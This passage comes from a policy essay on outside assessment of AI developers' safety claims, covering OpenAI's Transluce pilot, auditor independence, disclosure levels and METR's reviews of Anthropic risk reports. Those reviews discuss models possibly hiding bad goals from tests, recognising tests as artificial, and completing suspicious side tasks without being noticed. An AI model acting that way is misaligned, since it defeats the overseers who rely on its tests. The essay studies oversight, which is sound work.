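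The industry does lack standards, as Anthropic also says, but people can compare OpenAI's promise of employee-like access with an assessor's statement that it doesn't have that access without one. OpenAI may still keep the promise. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and the assessors are credible, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He points out that OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge. He thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the Accord, which requires much less.

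### The October dismissals

On 1 October, news came out that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that the company accuses them of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, without following the proper procedures.

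In a letter to OpenAI's board, the researchers say that they acted within their responsibilities and that their dismissal frightens those who remain. Most of the letter is about the risk that the text in which models reason could become unreadable to human supervisors. An OpenAI research manager wrote that he fully agreed with their recommendations on this, and that the company doesn't dismiss employees for raising concerns.

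Both accounts involve contact with outside evaluators, but the two sides dispute whether the researchers had permission to share what they shared. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, so giving information to outsiders was part of his job. That makes his account plausible, but it doesn't show that he followed the rules, and there isn't enough public evidence to settle the dispute.

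Korbak now says the November terms show OpenAI quietly retreating from an "awkward overpromise". He has an obvious grievance, but he knows better than most critics what an evaluator at OpenAI can see.

Whoever is right, other employees have learned that they could lose their jobs over a mistake in dealing with assessors. If the rules were vague, they would say as little as possible. Anthropic lets employees share everything outside a few named categories, so they at least know what they can't share. Developers could go further by accepting METR's proposal for private interviews, which would let employees speak to an assessor without a manager knowing.

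### What the Accord leaves out

Since the Accord has no rules on auditors' qualifications or conflicts of interest, a signatory could choose a consultancy that helped design its safety controls, or a new firm run by its former head of safety. It could also hire an auditor with no experience testing AI models.

American financial auditing has much stricter rules, which Congress adopted after the Enron accounting scandal. Enron's auditor had earned large consulting fees from the company while checking its accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit. It also required the lead partner on each audit to rotate off after five years, and members of an audit team to wait a year before taking certain senior finance jobs at the client.

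Companies still choose and pay their auditors under that system, but a committee of independent directors hires them, not the managers whose work the auditors check. The Accord's signatories could easily copy this, since each must have an independent board committee anyway. They could also have the auditor publish a list of its other contracts with the company. Neither step would need new research on evaluating AI, and a company could take both before its first audit.

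### Proposals for weakening the ties

The proposed remedies work on different ties, and none of them deals with all five.

| Remedy | What it would weaken | What it would leave | Use in AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled or public funding | The assessor's need for a particular developer's money | Its need for that developer's permission to enter | Anthropic supports it; no settled system exists |
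| Assignment by a third party | The developer's power to choose a friendly assessor | Control over access and publication | Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI does this |
| Cooling-off periods | The hope of a job at the developer | Fees and other contracts | OpenAI's protocols include them |
| Accreditation | The developer's freedom to hire someone unqualified or badly conflicted | The choice among accredited assessors | Brundage and colleagues propose it |

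Under pooled funding, each developer would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to its revenue, and the fund would pay the assessors. An assessor would then lose no income by writing a harsh report. The fund would still have to be outside the developers' control, or they could cut its budget after a bad year. Public money avoids that problem, but a government that wants to promote its AI industry may not want embarrassing reports either. Donations can help, although donors may have investments in AI companies.

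Having a third party assign the assessor would address selection more directly. Even without a full lottery, an outside body could name two or three qualified organisations for each review and choose among them. The developer could object on security grounds or because of a conflict of interest, and the body would decide whether the objection was reasonable. OpenAI already screens Transluce's staff for these reasons, but under this arrangement the outside body would make the final decision.

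A cooling-off period can serve both the public and the developer. Barring assessors from joining the developer they assessed makes it harder to reward leniency with a job, and barring them from joining a rival protects the developer's trade secrets. But in such a small field, talented people might avoid assessment work if long bans closed off most other employers. A one-year ban for anyone who led an assessment seems about right, by analogy with financial auditing.

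Accreditation first requires a standard. Transluce will report its working conditions using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate. If every assessor did this, outsiders could compare assessors' access and publication rights without reading four differently worded announcements, though the reports would not show whether an assessor was competent.

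As introduced in 2025, California's Senate Bill 813 would let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would be valuable because it would give developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm. But if several approved organisations competed for developers' business, each would have a reason to be lenient, so the attorney general would have to be willing to withdraw approval from the most lenient.

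Assembly Bill 1405, a more modest proposal, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report misconduct. Such a register would make it harder for a developer to hire an auditor with a bad record without anyone noticing, but it wouldn't test an auditor's skill or change who pays it.

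## How much of an assessment has to be published

Outsiders learn little from even an excellent independent assessment if the only published result is that the developer passed. How much more they need to see depends on what they want to conclude and on whether the developer or someone else made the judgement.

In one section of its February 2026 Risk Report, for example, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because the model did too well on most of the company's tests of autonomy for them to be informative. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest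 improvements to its tools.

### Four levels of disclosure

A developer or a reviewer could publish a judgement like this at four levels of detail.

| What is published | What an outsider can infer from a self-assessment | What an outsider can infer from an independent review |
|---|---|---|
| A bare verdict | The developer is willing to make the claim in public | Someone else agrees, for unknown reasons and after an unknown amount of work |
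| A verdict with its scope and limits | Which models and risks the claim covers, and when it stops applying | The same, plus how much the reviewer took on trust |
| Scores with reasons and evidence | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence the developer chose to show | Whether it follows, and whether the reviewer thinks anything important is missing |
| Enough material to repeat the judgement | Whether the developer was right, if someone takes the trouble to check | Whether the reviewer was right, if someone takes the trouble to check |

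If Anthropic's section gave only its verdict, readers would read only that the risk is very low. Including the scope and limits would make many readers more cautious, because they would learn that the claim covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not the later Claude Mythos Preview, and that it depends largely on the opinions of 16 people.

Readers learn much more from the reasons and evidence. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But five of the 16 had initially given a less reassuring answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. One never directly answered the question, so "none" was inaccurate. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic could have reported the same result if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, which is not very low.

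Readers know about the answer options because Anthropic shared the survey questions privately with METR, which described them in its review. To repeat the judgement, another team would need access to the model, the individual answers and the follow-up messages. METR saw only summaries of those messages.

Reviewers who judge the adequacy of a published framework can reach this last level just by adding their criteria and reasoning, much as SaferAI did when it published a quotation and an explanation for every score. But compliance reviews depend on internal records, so publishing enough for others to repeat one would usually mean publishing secrets.

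### What METR saw and concluded

METR first reviewed one of Anthropic's risk assessments in a 2025 pilot, and it reviewed two more in the first half of 2026. The pilot and the Opus 4.6 review were about the risk of sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that help bring about a later catastrophe.

| Assessment reviewed | What METR saw beyond the public text | METR's view | Time from start to publication |
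|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, test data, written answers and staff interviews | Agreed that the risk was low | 69 days |
| Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Five redacted passages, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found several supporting claims weak | 29 days |
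| R&D section of the February 2026 Risk Report (May 2026) | An internal review, some monitoring results and the survey questions | Agreed with the conclusion, but not that the report established it | 63 days |

In the pilot, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its conclusions would depend on. One was that Anthropic knew of no special reason to think the model's test results were misleading. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes the checklist but not the answers, which Anthropic kept confidential. To check for misrepresentation, METR then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. It completed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

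Anthropic changed one answer after METR asked for details. The company had said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, pressure that can teach a model to hide its intentions. When Anthropic looked again, it found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and it revised parts of its report. Nobody has suggested that the first answer was dishonest, but the company might well have left the mistake in a report that only its own staff had checked.

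METR still thought Anthropic was overconfident in some of its conclusions. Opus 4 might have learned to pursue bad aims without writing them down, in which case the tests could miss them. METR considered this unlikely, partly because the model had limited abilities.

METR had similar doubts about Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists METR as "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. METR suspected that the model could recognise some tests as artificial. It also said it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. A reviewer deciding before release wouldn't have had that evidence.

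The gap between verdict and reasons was widest in the review of the February Risk Report. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Other evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. If Anthropic had told the public only that METR agreed, the statement would have been true but quite misleading.

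### Keeping the first version

Anthropic published its pilot report on the same day as METR's review and an internal review (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*), so the public never saw an unreviewed version. In the two 2026 cases, Anthropic's assessment was already public when METR's review came out, so those cases are closer to self-assessment followed by review.

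Anthropic responded to criticism in all three cases. In the pilot, an earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. For Opus 4.6, METR removed 2 significant and 6 minor issues from its review after Anthropic revised its report. For the February Risk Report, METR removed 1 significant and 1 minor issue because it expected Anthropic to make changes, including a correction of the survey result.

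For both 2026 assessments, METR published a review of the text it originally received as well as an updated review, and METR (2026) recommends that people read the original review. That seems right, because the original review shows how good the developer's judgement was before anyone corrected it, which people need to know when deciding whether to accept self-assessment at sign-up. The updated review describes how good the document has become. If reviewers publish only their final verdicts, a developer that needed a lot of correction can look as careful as one that needed none.

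METR was also fairly open about how private information affected its views. In the Opus 4.6 review, it labelled issues that it had dropped or downgraded because of something Anthropic told it in correspondence. Readers can't check what Anthropic said, but they can see which of METR's judgements depend on it.

### Why developers keep things back

Secrecy is easiest to accept when it protects security. A compliance review that listed the attacks a company's monitoring fails to catch would help anyone planning such an attack. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions.

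Trade secret claims are harder to assess from outside, since almost anything a company does could interest a rival. But requiring developers to publish everything would penalise those with the best methods and might lead them to write less down.

Secrecy can also encourage candour. Anthropic might have been less willing to answer METR's checklist, and employees less willing to give interviews, if they had expected their answers to appear in the news. But Anthropic chose to publish its internal reviewers' criticism along with the pilot report, so publication evidently doesn't rule out all candour, at least at a company that has decided to be open.

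Brundage and colleagues accept that many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, and conclude that transparency alone can't justify trust in the leading developers. They also point out that people can rarely tell from public information whether a developer has softened or withheld negative findings. A reviewer with private access can address this problem, but only if the developer can't soften or withhold the reviewer's findings.

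### Rules for redactions

METR used four criteria to judge what Anthropic had removed from the pilot report:

- **Scope:** what kind of information is missing, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether the reviewer agrees with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether anything removed affects the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report.

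The pilot's redactions were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters its training data, trains its models and changes them between generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR found them reasonable, but asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted evidence that Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than an earlier model. The final report said Anthropic had shared an estimate with METR and gave some further details, so readers at least knew the evidence existed.

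Anthropic marked all five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report with footnotes, attributing four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR accepted all five, though it thought one of the four contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of another redacted passage with little downside. Such comments are valuable because readers of the public version can't tell whether a redaction covers a trade secret or something embarrassing.

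However, the criteria apply only to passages that a developer wrote and then removed, not to information it never put in the report. METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the things it shared only in correspondence. The R&D section of the February Risk Report had no specific redactions for METR to judge, yet it relied heavily on unpublished tests, monitoring and survey data. A developer could therefore pass review on every redaction and still publish very little. A reviewer can address this by also asking what evidence a reader would need to reach the same conclusion, and how much of it is in the public text.

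Anthropic's policy as of July 2026 lists four grounds for redacting a risk report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The list isn't exhaustive, but Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of every redaction and aims to give a brief reason for each. Version 3.0 of the policy, adopted in February, contained no such promise.

The July policy also requires Anthropic to commission an outside review if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the redactions would prevent a reader from meaningfully judging the conclusions. The rule sensibly calls for more outside checking when the public can see less. But Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. The head of its scaling policy, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust decides whether the redactions are that serious.

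When the August 2026 Risk Report came out, the Trust hadn't used its power to request a review of it, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed two sections anyway.

Reviewers under the compulsory procedure would receive a nearly complete report and have 30 days to comment publicly. METR completed three reviews in 2025 and early 2026, and only its review of Opus 4.6 took less than 30 days.

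### Who controls the reviewer's text

Anthropic could remove passages from METR's reviews as well as from its own reports. For both assessments in early 2026, it could also veto publication, but never did. Its only effect on the content of the Opus 4.6 review was that METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how the model's training had changed.

An unused veto offers limited reassurance, because the public can see only the reviews that a developer allowed. Anthropic did let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if it was never published. This protection is useful and has no downside for a developer that doesn't want to hide the result.

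The terms of review still varied in the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They saw only the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and Anthropic could veto their review, though it removed nothing. Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

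The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. If only the verdict of "low risk" had been published, outsiders would not have known about the disagreement.

The same day, METR published a second report on how fast Anthropic's AI development was accelerating. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates. The public got the main finding with less of the detail needed to challenge it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the stock market that month, so it may have had other reasons, good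 or bad, to be careful with such figures.

A reviewer's right to say that something is missing makes heavy redaction embarrassing and lets readers see which conclusions they have to take on trust, but it doesn't restore the missing information. The right is most useful when narrow categories of permitted redactions are also fixed in advance, as in the terms for METR's team inside Anthropic.

### Published answers and private reports

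Two existing schemes make nearly opposite choices about what the public sees. In 2023 the G7 countries started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies answer the same questions, including how they identify risks and secure their systems, and the public can read the answers.

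This is self-assessment with reasons. Because every company answers the same questions, a reader can compare two companies or notice that one has avoided a question. But the reader can't tell whether the answers are true or what a company has left out. Williams and Freund have the same reservation about Anthropic's risk reports, which they consider valuable for transparency but still largely dependent on self-reporting.

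The Global Network Initiative, founded in 2008, deals with how technology companies respond to government demands to censor users or hand over their data. Its members include companies, human rights groups, investors and academics. Outside assessors examine each company and report to the initiative's board. The board judges whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow the shared principles, and the public sees a summary.

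Assessors under this arrangement can discuss cases that a company could not describe in public, such as a secret request for someone's messages. A board that includes a company's critics is also a better audience than the company's own managers. But the public learns little more than the verdict and its scope, and has to trust a board on which companies also have seats.

Neither scheme would be enough on its own for AI safety frameworks, but they could be combined. A developer could publish its answers to a common set of questions, and an assessor with access could report privately on whether those answers were accurate and complete. The public would then read the developer's reasons alongside an outsider's opinion of them. METR's reviews of Anthropic already work roughly this way, except that no independent board receives the confidential version.

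Governments could also receive the parts of an assessment that the public can't see. Brundage and colleagues propose redacted audit reports for outsiders, with full ones for boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Unlike a reader of a summary, a government has the authority to act on a secret finding. But it may not want an embarrassing finding to come out, so a full report to officials can't replace a public one.

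Employees who see the full report could also object if the public version gave a false impression. Anthropic promises to share each final, unredacted risk report with at least 200 of its staff. In February it had promised the unredacted version to all staff with regular clearance, but most of them now receive a minimally redacted one.

### Trust gained and trust deserved

Developers often say they want outside assessments to build public trust. An assessment can raise trust without giving people any better reason for it, as TRUSTe's privacy seals may have done. It can also give people good reasons to trust a developer less.

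METR's review of Opus 4.6 discusses Anthropic's report that the model was much better than earlier ones at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic later told METR privately that the experiment behind this claim had methodological problems and had probably overstated the ability. METR became slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Both reactions were reasonable, and they show why a developer might hesitate to be as candid with the public, which may remember only that an experiment went wrong.

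For this reason, asking people whether a certificate makes them trust a developer more is a poor way to judge the certificate. A better experiment would show some people a sound assessment and others a flawed one, and randomly vary whether they also saw the reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certificate without reasons raised trust by 10 points out of 100 in both cases. Readers would trust the developers more but be no better at telling a sound assessment from a flawed one. If the published reasons raised trust by 15 points for the sound assessment and lowered it by 15 for the flawed one, the average change would be zero, but readers would be far better at distinguishing the two.

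Most customers will never read 20 pages of reasoning about a model's ability to deceive its testers, but they can still benefit if specialists do. Specialists can't find flaws in the reasoning if only the verdict is published. If 100 specialists read the reasoning independently, and each had only a 2% chance of noticing a particular flaw, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would find it. The true figure would be lower because real readers tend to share blind spots.
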